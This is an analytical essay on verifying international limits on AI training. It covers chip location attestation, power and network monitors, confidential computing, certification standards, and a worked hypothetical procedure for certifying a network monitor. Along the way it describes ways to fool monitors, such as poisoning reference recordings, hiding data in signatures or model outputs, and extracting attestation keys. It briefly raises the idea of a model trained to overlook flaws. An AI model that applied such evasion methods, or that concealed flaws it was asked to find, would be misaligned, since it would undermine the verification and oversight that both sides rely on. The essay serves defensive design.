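An agreement that limits AI training would send inspectors into data centers full of nearly identical computers, where they could tell little by looking about what the machines are computing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines three things inspectors might have to establish: where the AI chips are, whether known chips are carrying out a large training run, and whether a test result really comes from the model its owner names.

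*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty that would ban training runs of more than $10^{24}$ arithmetic operations and monitor runs above $10^{22}$. States would have to declare every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Sixteen such chips would need about a week to reach the monitoring threshold and about two years to reach the ban threshold.

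No tool settles any of these questions alone. Each supports a narrower claim, which the parties would have to certify:

| Tool | Claim to certify | What the claim leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras and seals | Nobody has removed a chip or opened a rack unnoticed since the last visit | How many chips the building held at the start |
| Location attestation | The holder of this chip's key is within a certain distance of a known server | Whether the key is still in the chip |
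| Signed workload record | This chip ran this program on these data | Whether the operator has handed over every record |
| Power sensor with analysis software | The chip's electricity use resembles that of the declared work | What the chip computed |
| Network monitor | These fingerprints cover everything that passed through this cable | Whether data left by another route |
| Trusted cluster that re-runs samples | The declared program gives the declared result | Whether other work ran alongside it |

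### Where the chips are

The IAEA's experience best fits cameras and seals, which are also popular. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals and found on-site inspectors in seven, tamper-proof cameras in five, verification features inside the chips in four, and re-running of declared work in three.

A data centre would break its seals far more often than a fuel store does. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, estimate from Meta's figures that hardware fails about once per 50,000 chip-hours. A site with 200,000 chips would therefore have

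$$\frac{200{,}000 \times 24}{50{,}000} = 96$$

failures a day. If a third of them required a technician to open a rack, inspectors would face about thirty legitimately broken seals every day. They would also have to follow the chips that come out, because under the draft treaty a broken chip counts as a working one until its owner destroys it under supervision.

With location attestation, nobody has to visit. A server asks the chip for an attestation and measures how long the signed reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives after 4 milliseconds came from at most

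$$\frac{300{,}000 \text{ km/s} \times 0.004 \text{ s}}{2} = 600 \text{ km}$$

away. That can often show which country a chip is in, but not which building. Scher and Thiergart regard the protection of the chip's private key as the main security problem. Someone who extracts the key can leave a cheap computer near the server to answer the questions and ship the chip abroad. Certifying this tool would mostly mean certifying how well the chip protects its key.

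Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software that estimates which country a chip is in from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers. Such features alarm China. In July 2025, while American lawmakers were calling for location tracking in exported chips, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over possible back doors in the company's H20 chip. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors.

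### Whether they are training a large model

The most direct evidence would come from the chips, whose low-level software could record which program ran on which data and sign the record. But an operator can withhold a record, so inspectors would also have to add up the chip-hours. A site with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. At half its rated speed, each chip performs about $1.8 \times 10^{18}$ operations an hour, so a forbidden run of $10^{24}$ operations needs roughly 560,000 chip-hours. That is under 8% of the total, so the records have to account for the rest with an error smaller than that.

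Nvidia's H100 already has counters for the operations it performs, but engineers designed them to find faults, and software can reach them through the firmware. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rates tamper-resistant metering on the chip as still needing research. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop it, and another four years before enough chips have it. The mechanisms that a treaty most needs are the least mature of the 20 in Ansari's survey.

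Sensors outside the chip are further along. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cable of a single Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings. Their software distinguished training, ordinary use of a finished model and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. An operator could replay old readings from the chip's own power meter, but would have to change the computation to fool an outside probe. The software caught only 48% to 88% of cases in which small training updates were hidden among ordinary answers, depending on the model. Adding a rule to detect the brief dip in power during an update raised this to at least 98%.

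Gargiulo and Kulp's software needed examples of training. The method in Kimpson (2026), *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used only recordings of permitted work and raised an alarm at anything else. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden in declared work on the test day, typically within three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, a thousand chips would produce about 110 false alarms an hour, but the rate is very uncertain because it is based on one alarm. The experiment also used only one chip and a model far smaller than today's leading ones.

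The software in Kimpson's study set its alarm threshold from reference recordings of about 28 minutes of permitted work. The most important result for certification is that adding 90 seconds of training to those recordings made the software miss the best-hidden training run entirely. It still recognised training that nobody had tried to hide, so it would have passed a simple test. Even if the parties certified the probe and every line of the software, an operator who secretly ran training during the reference recording could make the monitor miss well-hidden training later. Inspectors would have to witness the recording and later test the monitor with training that closely resembles the declared work.

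One meter might be enough for a whole building. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports detecting, in simulations, at least 96% of training runs that the operator did not try to hide, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The best evasion tactic hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the method still caught at least 87% of runs that used it.

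Network monitors offer a different kind of evidence. The device that Cankaya and colleagues propose would sit on every link between the data centre and the outside world. It would overwrite the parts of each message where somebody could hide information, release messages on a fixed schedule, and send the inspectorate only a fingerprint of their contents. The operator would keep the contents. Later, the inspectorate would pick fingerprints at random, and the operator would have to produce the matching data in a secure facility. If 0.1% of the records were false, 3,200 such challenges would find at least one with a probability of

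$$1 - 0.999^{3200} \approx 96\%.$$

Even a perfect monitor of this kind would leak data, because a re-run cannot fully reproduce the slight variations in a model's answers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that an operator could hide about 0.1 bits in each token (a word or part of one). In the worst case, 200,000 chips each producing 2,000 tokens a second could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to transfer a one-terabyte model in less than three days. A specification would therefore need to set a maximum leakage rate. Nobody has built the device yet, and a software simulation ran about 2,500 times too slowly for a single modern link. However, other engineers have cleaned traffic in a similar way at full speed.

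A slow cable may be easier to certify. Scher and Thiergart suggest grouping chips, for example 128 at a time, with fast connections within each group but only a very slow one to everything else. The slow connection can carry text answers but not the updates that chips exchange in a large distributed training run. Inspectors would have to check the cable's capacity and make sure that no other cable connects the group to the outside.

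### Which model the operator ran

Inspectors can check a declared training run or test by repeating randomly chosen parts of it. The operator will not hand over its model, so the work has to happen in a cluster that both sides trust. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes an arrangement in which the inspectorate supplies, secures and operates the computers, while the inspected side controls what information leaves the room.

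If the cluster uses the same model of chip as the operator, a back door in that model could make a false result look right in both places. But another manufacturer's chips give slightly different numbers because they round differently, so the comparison needs a tolerance that a cheat could exploit. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that inspectors could combine the two approaches by running the work on the operator's type of chip and having the operator convert the code for a second type.

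Confidential computing would avoid the need for a separate cluster. It uses a protected area of a processor that is supposed to keep programs and data secret even from the machine's owner. Both sides approve a test program, the processor runs it on the secret model, and only the signed result comes out. The UK AI Security Institute has tried this with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. The parties would have to certify the test program as well as the processor, because a program that returns more than a short result could leak parts of the model.

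### Who would build and approve the tools

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* is the most specific of the three main proposals on how to build and check devices. For monitors outside the chips, it recommends one open design, as simple as possible, that all parties have examined and perhaps developed together. The inspected side would oversee manufacturing, scan the finished devices and take apart a random sample. The inspectorate would use suppliers it trusts and inspect the enclosures for tampering. Specialists, possibly from intelligence agencies, would attack the designs before any devices are installed. Institutional questions are deliberately outside the proposal's scope, so it does not specify who would issue the approval.

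Scher and Thiergart focus on what each tool could do and how long it would take to develop. They expect most of the tools to need years of research, and they call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". Until the tools are ready, they would rely on more physical access for inspectors.

The draft treaty is clearest about approval. A technical body would choose and update the verification methods, but any member of an Executive Council could veto its decisions. This combines the IAEA's approval by technical staff with a political check like the OPCW's, except that the council's only members at first would be the United States and China. Any other country with a large data centre would have to accept tools on which it had no vote. The article on chip use sets no tests for the tools either.

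If the technical body finds that the available methods cannot give enough assurance, the chips must be switched off. This is a good default because it gives operators a strong interest in tools that work. But the veto, read literally, also covers this finding, so each of the two powers could keep its own chips running. The draft also lets the head of the technical body change training limits immediately in an emergency, for up to thirty days, but not verification methods, so one council member could block the repair of a faulty monitor.

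### When the manufacturer controls the keys

The IAEA owns its cameras and can decide which keys to recognise. When an AI chip provides attestation, the inspected company owns the chip, and the chip's manufacturer, which may belong to either side, has vouched for the key.

Technical standards at least distinguish these jobs. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) lists the main ones from the Internet Engineering Task Force: an architecture for remote attestation from 2023, a format for signed statements from 2025, and drafts from May 2026 on how to report the results. The architecture defines separate roles for vouching for a device's key, supplying the approved fingerprints, and checking the device against them. In a treaty, a different organisation could fill each role. At present, Nvidia both certifies the keys in its chips and publishes the approved fingerprints of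 their firmware.

If the US government ordered Nvidia to certify a false key, Chinese inspectors in an American data centre would probably not notice. American inspectors would have the same problem with Huawei's chips in China. The standards do not help because they do not specify who controls the keys.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that the inspectorate could take over approving firmware if the chip lets it revoke the manufacturer's key. The two sides could then start a machine together under protected conditions and record its fingerprint as the approved value. But the manufacturer would still have designed the chip, and the operator would depend on a foreign inspectorate for urgent security updates. Firmware can also change several times a year, much more often than the OPCW's laptops do, and each update changes the fingerprint.

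A shared flaw is also much more expensive to fix in AI chips. In 2017, researchers led by Masaryk University in the Czech Republic found that a software library in Infineon's security chips generated weak keys. The library had passed security certification, and about 750,000 Estonian identity cards relied on it. Estonia could issue new certificates for the cards, but a flaw in an AI chip's permanent memory might require replacing the chip. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

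### What researchers have already broken

Attestation has failed in practice. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack on the protected areas of current Intel and AMD server processors. They extracted attestation keys using physical access to a server and equipment that cost less than $1,000. Such a key lets someone pass off an unprotected machine as a protected one. The researchers showed that the attack also undermined the confidential computing of Nvidia's AI chips, which depends on the server's main processor. Another team, led from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, had already defeated protections in processors with an older type of memory, using a device that cost about $50.

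Intel and AMD responded that their products are not meant to withstand physical attacks of this kind. That is reasonable if the customer is a bank renting computers from a reputable cloud company. Under a treaty, however, the inspected party owns the building, employs the technicians and can take as long as it likes. The server's memory connections are exposed by the standard that IAEA designers apply to their own cables.

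*Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities that researchers found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's confidential computing and related security features. A firmware update can fix some such flaws, but it cannot undo a forgery that the inspectorate has already accepted.

Checking the chips themselves will not be enough any time soon. Cankaya and colleagues cite an April 2026 survey of ways to verify how a chip was designed and made, in which Ilhan and colleagues concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable opponent.

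### Three possible owners

Manufacturers have already built vendor attestation into many chips, and it can show which program ran, whereas an outside sensor can only infer this. However, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) points out that users have to trust the hardware vendor as well as the protected area. Cryptographic proofs that a computation was correct remove the need for this trust, but they still take too much computation for routine use with large models.

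A device that the inspectorate owns works even if the chip reports false information. It can also be much simpler than an AI chip, and the inspectorate can replace it when someone finds a flaw. The inspected side has reason to worry, though, because researchers have used electrical and magnetic signals to reconstruct the structure and even the parameters of AI models. The parties could reduce this risk by specifying a low maximum measurement rate that the hardware cannot exceed, much as the OPCW limits what its chemical analyser may show. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded ten million measurements a second, but their software did almost as well when they kept only one in 256.

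Joint production is the natural choice for equipment that handles secrets, such as the trusted cluster, but it can be slow, as the warhead projects showed. Cankaya and colleagues try to avoid most of this difficulty by dividing their network monitor. Each side supplies the processors it must rely on, and the other side monitors their output through passive optical splitters, which copy the light in a fibre. The inspected side can then confirm that the inspectorate receives only fingerprints, without trusting the processor that computes them. If this works in hardware, each side would have to certify far fewer foreign parts.

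Of the three, inspectorate-owned sensors look like the best starting point, together with cameras and restricted cables. They suit chips already in use, although covering every chip would take millions of devices. Vendor attestation is still worth collecting to check for inconsistencies, as the IAEA does with an operator's own data. It should not be the only evidence until a chip's key can stay secure even when a hostile owner has the chip for months.

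### What a commercial certificate covers

Governments already run certification schemes for secure products. Under Common Criteria, an international standard, the manufacturer states what its product protects against and under what conditions. A licensed laboratory checks those claims, and a national authority issues the certificate. Assurance levels run from 1 to 7 and measure how thoroughly the laboratory checked, so a product can have a high level and a narrow claim. The certificate also applies only under the stated conditions. For example, the standard requirements for network equipment assume that somebody protects the device physically, and that assumption fails when the inspected party owns the building.

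FIPS 140-3, a US standard administered jointly with Canada, covers the cryptographic module, which is the part of a product that stores keys and performs encryption. At the second security level, tampering with the module must leave visible signs. The third level adds a response to intrusion, such as erasing the keys, and the fourth adds protection against extreme temperatures and voltages. These requirements are close to what the IAEA wants from a sealed housing. But each certificate covers only particular versions of the hardware and firmware, and it does not cover whether the data were true before the module signed them.

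Certified products also fail. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* reports that a graduate student with a laptop broke a highly certified Intel security module in 2020. The same research found a similar weakness in a Common Criteria-certified chip from STMicroelectronics.

A more basic problem is that each certificate depends on a government. From 2006, the American standards agency NIST recommended a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG, and certified products could use it. In 2007, two Microsoft researchers showed that whoever had chosen its constants might be able to predict its output. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 suggested that the National Security Agency was behind this back door, and NIST withdrew the generator in 2014. A laboratory that checked products against the standard would have approved products containing the back door.

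China and Russia are also outside the arrangement under which countries recognise each other's Common Criteria certificates, and its members generally recognise only those at the lower levels. Neither Common Criteria nor FIPS 140-3 tests how often a power sensor misses a training run, or whether it reveals anything about the operator's model. The certificates could still save work on ordinary components. If a network monitor needs a module that erases its keys when someone opens the case, the parties could start with one that has passed FIPS 140-3 at level 3 or 4 and have their own experts attack it.

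## A certification procedure for an AI verification tool, worked through

The procedure below is hypothetical and covers one device, a monitor on a data centre's network cables. No government or organisation has proposed it. It draws on OPCW and IAEA methods where they fit, and its figures are illustrative unless a source is named.

Suppose an agreement lets data centres run finished AI models but not train large ones. An operator with 200,000 chips divides them into groups of 128, with fast connections inside each group and only one slow cable out, as Scher and Thiergart suggest. That makes 1,563 groups, and each outgoing cable gets a monitor. An optical splitter sends the monitor a copy of the light in the cable, and the monitor counts the outgoing data. Once a minute it sends the inspectorate a signed record of whether the group stayed within its limit.

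Counting outgoing data is enough, because one group's training updates have to leave before another group can receive them. If each chip writes 2,000 tokens a second, at about four bytes per token, the group's answers need

$$128 \times 2{,}000 \times 4 \times 8 \approx 8.2 \text{ million bits per second},$$

so the parties set the limit at 10 megabits. A full set of updates for a model with 100 billion parameters, at two bytes each, is 200 gigabytes. Sending it at 10 megabits per second would take 44 hours, and ordinary distributed training exchanges updates every few seconds.

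### The claim and the opponents

The claim to certify is that no more than 75 megabytes left this group through this cable in a given minute. It doesn't cover a second cable that the inspectors missed, or computation within the group. At half their rated speed, 128 H100 chips would need about 181 days to reach the draft treaty's ban threshold of $10^{24}$ operations, so an operator could break that treaty inside a single group without exceeding the data limit. To prevent this, the parties would have to use smaller groups or add another check, such as a power sensor. The certificate should state what it doesn't cover, because ministers will otherwise take it as proof that nobody is training.

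The monitor has two possible opponents. The inspected state controls the building, and the inspectorate, or a government with influence over it, might use the monitor to spy on the operator.

### Requirements that a laboratory can test

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* advises caution with verification tools that can also enforce rules, for example by requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. This monitor avoids the problem because it only receives a copy of the light and cannot cut the connection. The operator may also encrypt everything before it reaches the splitter, since the monitor only counts. If the monitor had a hidden memory, the inspectorate would then be unable to read the data stored in it.

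| Requirement | Whom it protects | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Counts outgoing data to within 0.1% in every minute | Inspectorate | Send known amounts, including sudden bursts and malformed messages |
| Reports a loss of light within one second | Inspectorate | Unplug, bend and swap the fibre |
| Erases its keys when somebody opens the case | Inspectorate | Drill, chill and overheat several units |
| Sends one record of fixed length a minute and nothing else | Inspected state | Send two streams of equal size but different content, then compare the records and any radio signals |
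| Cannot block or change traffic | Inspected state | Cut the monitor's power and check that traffic continues |

The signature on each record could still hide a message. Each 2.4-kilobyte signature looks like random data, and many signature methods allow a great number of valid signatures for the same record. A corrupt monitor could encode a message by choosing among them, hiding up to 3.5 megabytes a day in the signatures on 1,440 records. Designers of warhead detectors ruled out secret keys for a similar reason.

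For a network monitor, the parties could accept a secret key on two conditions. The specification would have to prescribe a signing method that produces exactly one signature for each record, and the inspectorate would have to replace the key every year and give the expired one to the host. The host would then recalculate the year's signatures and look for any that differ. This check would reveal a leak only after the key had expired, but an inspectorate that expects the check has good reason not to leak data through the signatures. Both sides would keep copies of all the records, so nobody could use an expired key to rewrite them unnoticed.

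The false-alarm requirement is expensive to test. The 1,563 monitors produce about 2.25 million records a day. If one in ten million wrongly showed a breach, inspectors would face a false alarm every four or five days, which seems tolerable. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher, a laboratory needs about 30 million records without an error. With 100 test units that takes

$$\frac{30{,}000{,}000}{100 \times 1{,}440} \approx 208 \text{ days}.$$

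A test version that produced a record every second would finish in three and a half days, but its software would differ slightly from the software the parties want to certify. A sensible compromise is to run the fast version first and keep the 100 ordinary units running while the states debate the device.

### Approving the function and testing the model

The member states could vote on the device, or the inspectorate's technical staff could authorise it. A vote gives the states control but can take more than a year, as it did for the OPCW's temperature logger. Staff authorisation is quicker, but a state might then find that a device in its data centres does something the state never agreed to.

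The two methods suit different questions. The states should decide what a monitor may sense, store and transmit, because that is a political matter. They would vote on a one-page description saying that the monitor counts outgoing data, sends a fixed record and may not read content. The staff should then decide whether a particular model of monitor fits the description, which is a technical matter. If the United States and China insist on a veto, as they probably would, the vote on the description is the best place for it. A veto there could still do harm by keeping a tool out, but it couldn't block a repair to 1,563 monitors already installed.

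The staff then have to choose who attacks the model. A single laboratory is cheap and keeps the drawings in few hands, but its government could keep a flaw for its own use. Suppose a laboratory finds any given flaw with a probability of 60%. Three laboratories that worked independently would miss it with a probability of only

$$0.4^3 = 6.4\%.$$

Real laboratories use similar methods and miss similar flaws, so the gain would be smaller. The stronger reason to use laboratories from rival states is that if one government wants to hide a flaw, its rival will want to report it.

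Planted flaws would help here too. If the inspectorate secretly puts ten flaws into the test units, a laboratory that holds back what it finds can't tell which flaws are real, so each one it conceals may count against it as a miss. The drawback is that somebody has to keep the list of planted flaws secret and make certain that none of them ends up in the final product.

### Building the program from its source

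Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a program called a compiler turns it into the file that the monitor runs. Reading the source is of little use if the monitor runs something else. The states can check this with a reproducible build:

1. The inspectorate publishes the source code, the exact version of the compiler and all its settings.
2. Each laboratory compiles the code on its own computers.
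3. Each computes the fingerprint of the resulting file.
4. If the fingerprints agree, the inspectorate enters that fingerprint in the certificate.
5. At installation, both sides read the monitor's memory chip with their own readers and compare.

The files often differ at first for harmless reasons, such as a date the compiler inserts, and the programmers have to remove these differences one by one. Haddal and colleagues recommend keeping fingerprints on paper as well, where a network intruder cannot change them. Reading the memory chip directly also avoids trusting the monitor's own report about its software, which matters because researchers have extracted attestation keys from commercial processors.

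Compilers can be corrupt too. In 1984 Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, showed that a compiler can insert a back door that appears nowhere in the source code, and can build the same behaviour into new versions of itself. If every laboratory used the same corrupt compiler, their fingerprints would still match. The known remedy is to rebuild the compiler from its source with the help of an unrelated one and compare the result with the original. An attacker would have to corrupt both compilers to avoid detection.

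On balance, the parties should publish the monitor's source code rather than let only approved experts read it in a guarded room. Secrecy usually makes an attacker's work harder, but the most dangerous attacker here is a member state, which has to see the code before it can accept the monitor. A guarded room would therefore mostly keep out independent researchers who might report a flaw. Publication would help criminals and states outside the agreement, but they have less access to the cables. The code should also be short. At 100 lines an hour, one person can read 10,000 lines in 100 hours.

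### Examination by states

Every state may then obtain two finished monitors and take them apart. The OPCW allows 30 days for familiarisation with a new model. Sixty days seems fairer, at least the first time, for a device that will stay in the building for years.

To object to the model at this point, a state must name the requirement that the monitor fails and describe a test that shows the failure. The laboratories repeat the test within 30 days. A veto would let a state block every monitor it disliked without giving a reason, and if the state could only comment, the inspectorate could ignore a real danger. After the 60 days, the state may object only to individual units, unless it learns something new about the model.

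The hard case is a panel that is still divided on day 90. Keeping the monitor out would let a state delay verification by raising complicated objections, but installing it might force the host to accept a device that endangers its secrets. A better default is to let the host keep the monitor out until the panel agrees, provided it accepts and pays for human inspectors in the meantime. A state seriously worried about a hidden transmitter might prefer that, and a state that only wants to delay would gain little.

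Judging by the OPCW's record, the whole procedure would take about 16 months. The vote on the function would take 417 days, with the laboratory tests running at the same time, and the examination would take another 60 days.

### Installing the monitors and checking their records

Inspectors pick the units at random from a larger stock and watch them from then on. At each cable, both sides check the memory chip and let the monitor generate its keys. They write down the public keys, fit the splitter and seal the case. If a team needs half an hour per cable, one team would need 98 working days to finish the site, and ten teams would need about ten. They also have to trace every other cable that leaves the racks, which could easily take longer than installing the monitors.

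The inspectorate's computers check the signature, number and time of each record. They also compare the monitor's totals, which it keeps on site under joint seal, with the counters in the operator's network switches. The operator controls these counters but would have to falsify them consistently. Inspectors can also send a known amount of data through a cable without warning and check whether the totals record it correctly.

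How much a missing record matters depends on the cable. At 10 megabits per second, at most 75 megabytes can leave in a minute. Data centres also use links of 400 gigabits per second, which could carry

$$\frac{400 \times 10^9 \times 60}{8} = 3 \times 10^{12} \text{ bytes}$$

in the same minute. Three terabytes is enough for fifteen full exchanges of training updates, or for a copy of a one-terabyte model with room to spare. If the operator installs a fast cable and promises to use it slowly, every lost minute is serious. The specification should therefore require a cable and connectors that are physically slow, so that the monitor is the second safeguard and a brief power cut is only a nuisance.

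A certificate lists the hardware version, the software's fingerprint, the approved function and an expiry date. The inspectorate renews it after a new round of test attacks on the device. It revokes the certificate for a single unit if somebody has opened the case, and for the whole type if a laboratory shows that it can forge or suppress the device's records. A revoked monitor stays in the building under joint seal until both sides have examined it, much as the OPCW treats excluded equipment.

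### How long a change should wait

Three examples show how the OPCW's waiting times would work for the monitor:

| Change | Example | Wait under the OPCW's rules | Wait in the hypothetical procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| New kind of device | The monitor also reads the content of messages | No fixed period; 417 days for the temperature logger | Until the states have voted |
| Revised specification | The limit falls from 10 megabits per second to 2 | 60 days for comments, then until the Council decides | 60 days for comments, then at most 30 for a decision |
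| Security patch | A programmer corrects an error that lets an intruder stop the count | 30 days, if the patch counts as a new model | 48 hours, provisionally |

A long wait is right for a monitor that reads messages, because it would be a different device in the same box. Lowering the limit is a smaller change, but the parties will probably need to do it at some point. Scher and Thiergart list progress in distributed training among the main difficulties for verification. If engineers learn to compress training updates a thousandfold, the 44 hours would fall to under three minutes. Under the OPCW decision of 2003, revisions are to be completed "in an expeditious manner", but the Council has no deadline. A state that was training secretly over slow cables could use the lack of a deadline to keep the old limit.

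The OPCW's rules fit security patches worst, since the organisation wrote them for objects. If the monitor needed six critical patches a year, each waited 30 days and the waits did not overlap, it would spend

$$6 \times 30 = 180 \text{ days}$$

a year with a known flaw. In practice some waits would overlap. If the patches arrived at random, the expected share of the year with at least one open flaw would be

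$$1 - e^{-6 \times 30/365} \approx 39\%,$$

or about 142 days. With a wait of 48 hours the total is at most 12 days.

Six patches may be too few for the first year. *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could* (Geller, 2026) describes how the security company Forescout used an AI system to examine ten widely used TCP/IP stacks, the software that lets small devices communicate over a network. The system helped Forescout's researchers find 99 vulnerabilities in 90 hours, work they estimated would otherwise have taken nine months. A network monitor could easily contain such a stack. The best way to reduce the number of patches is to leave the stack out and send the records through a simple one-way line to a separate computer that handles the internet connection.

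Giving 30 days' notice can also be worse than saying nothing. Every state learns that the monitors have a flaw, and the inspected state has a month to find it by comparing the old program with the new one, and then to exploit it.

### Emergency changes

An emergency route is also the obvious way to secretly add a function that the states would refuse, so the definition of an emergency should be narrow. A patch qualifies only if somebody has shown on a test unit that the flaw it fixes lets an attacker forge, suppress or read records, or take control of the monitor. The patch may not add any input, stored data or transmission, or change the length of the record. A limit of perhaps 200 changed lines keeps the patch short enough for several people to read in a day.

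A typical case might run as follows:

1. A laboratory demonstrates the flaw to the inspectorate, which stops relying on the monitors and sends inspectors to the sites.
2. When the inspectors have arrived, the inspectorate publishes the old and new source code with every difference marked.
3. Within 24 hours, laboratories from at least two rival states build the new program, confirm its fingerprint and check that it adds no function.
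4. Within 48 hours of publication, the inspectorate installs the patch for provisional use.
5. Within 60 days, the laboratories attack the new version and the states comment. The inspectorate then confirms it or orders a better one.

The inspectors travel before publication because the host learns where the flaw is as soon as it sees the code. If the laboratories reject the patch in the last step, the inspectorate can't go back to the old program, which still has the flaw. The monitors stay untrusted and the human inspectors stay on site until there is a better version.

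The parties also have to decide how many laboratories must agree to suspend the monitors or restore trust in them. One laboratory should be able to suspend them by demonstrating a working attack, but restoring trust should require two laboratories from rival sides to agree on the patch. Without the demonstration requirement, a state could more easily abuse the low bar for suspension to fill its rival's data centres with human inspectors. Either side could block the patch, but doing so would keep the inspectors in its own data centres as well as its rival's.

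Human inspection is a realistic fallback for a limited time. Inspectors can check that the slow cables are still there and that nobody lays another, though they can't count data by eye. Staffing one post around the clock takes about five people, so two posts in each of ten halls would need 100. At $200,000 each per year, including travel, they would cost about $1.6 million for 30 days. That is bearable for a site whose chips would cost about $6 billion at $30,000 each. Finding 100 trained inspectors at a day's notice is the bigger problem, and an agreement covering many large sites would need a standing reserve.

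Staff interviews and protected whistleblower channels could run all the time, and a flaw in the monitor wouldn't affect them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists them among the measures that need the least preparation, but describes their effectiveness as unclear because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

### When a signature method fails

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI on a discovery that would severely strain this procedure. While testing unreleased AI models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are not an immediate threat to the public. They did not name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods.

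If the monitors had used one of the older signature methods, the inspectorate would have had to decide whether to suspend them all without knowing whether that method was affected. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. Under a US-China agreement, the United States would therefore have known about a possible flaw in the monitors before China did.

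Old records would be in doubt too, because the weaknesses lie in the mathematics and have always existed. The companies are not publishing exactly when they found them, and a third party might have found them earlier. Records that reached both sides' archives before anyone could forge them would still be reliable, but nobody could establish when forgery became possible.

Replacing the method after such an announcement is slow if nobody has prepared for it. Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward the migration of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems earlier. Both companies have large security teams and full control over their own computers, yet their deadline at the end of June is 207 days after the announcement.

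An ordinary software update isn't enough to move a monitor to a new signature method. The monitor also needs a new key, and it would normally sign the new public key with its old key so that the inspectorate can recognise it. If the host can forge the old signature, it can introduce a false key in the monitor's name. The replacement therefore has to be in place before the host can forge that signature.

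The specification should require two signature methods based on unrelated mathematics, with both public keys recorded on paper at installation. NIST's standards include two such methods. ML-DSA relies on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, while SLH-DSA relies only on hash functions. The monitor could sign every record with ML-DSA and, once an hour, sign a fingerprint of the last 60 records with SLH-DSA. The hourly signatures are larger, at about 8 kilobytes each, but manageable at 24 a day. If ML-DSA fails, the inspectorate can rely on the hourly signatures while its teams visit the sites to install a third method.

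Relying on a single new method would be risky. The post-quantum standards are unharmed, according to the companies' statement, but new methods can fail too. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how researchers used the model Claude Mythos Preview to significantly weaken HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. Like ML-DSA, HAWK relies on lattices, though on a different problem. No production system was affected. Using two signatures is a small burden compared with losing every monitor at once if a single method fails.

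The procedure also needs a standard of evidence for a claim that somebody has broken a method. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) observes that a complete break is very easy to verify, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers keys and signs chosen messages. A state that had found such a break would be unlikely to hand over the code, but it could prove its claim without doing so. The inspectorate would create a new pair of keys, destroy the private key, and send the state the public key with a newly written message. A valid signature on that message would show that the method is broken without revealing how the state broke it.

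This doesn't work for a discovery that makes an attack a thousand times faster but still too slow to carry out. According to the same article, machine-checked proofs can help in such cases, but experts have to check that the theorem states the right thing. Such a discovery is a reason to replace the method through the ordinary revision, with its 60 days for comments, but not to declare an emergency.

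### How often to attack the monitor again

The IAEA's method of testing a device thoroughly before authorising it works best if attackers improve slowly, and they no longer do. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how well AI models can break into simulated company networks. In April 2026 it reported the first model to get through a small, weakly defended one. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into a much better protected network in every completed run. AISI had not planted any route into it. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in every attempt.

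The attacks were also cheap. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the median run with GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools.

These results don't show that the models could break a network monitor. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a router error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The target network also consisted of Windows computers, which have far more places to attack than 10,000 lines of code behind a passive splitter. Forescout's experiment with TCP/IP stacks is a closer comparison, but its results are not much more reassuring.

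AISI's two reports came less than eight months apart. At that pace, a monitor certified for two years, or even one, could face attackers of a kind that did not exist when the laboratories tested it. It would be more reasonable to repeat the attack every three months with the best available models, with an extra round whenever a new model solves a standard test that its predecessors could not. If a run against the monitor cost as much as one against AISI's network, 200 runs would cost $33,600. Human experts could still do a full vulnerability assessment once a year.

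Frequent attacks will uncover more flaws and so lead to more patches, which adds to the load on states with few specialists. If the program stays small, the load should fall over time because each round leaves fewer flaws to find. It would not fall this way if developers kept adding features.

Access to the models is a harder problem. Anthropic and OpenAI are strengthening the safeguards that stop their models from helping with new attacks on widely used cryptography, and they have tightened security around their most capable models. An inspectorate with an ordinary subscription would therefore test its monitors with weaker tools than those available to a government that has its own arrangement with a developer. The agreement should require the parties to give the certifying laboratories supervised access to models without these restrictions. The laboratories should use models from both American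 and Chinese developers, since a developer could train a model to overlook a certain kind of flaw.

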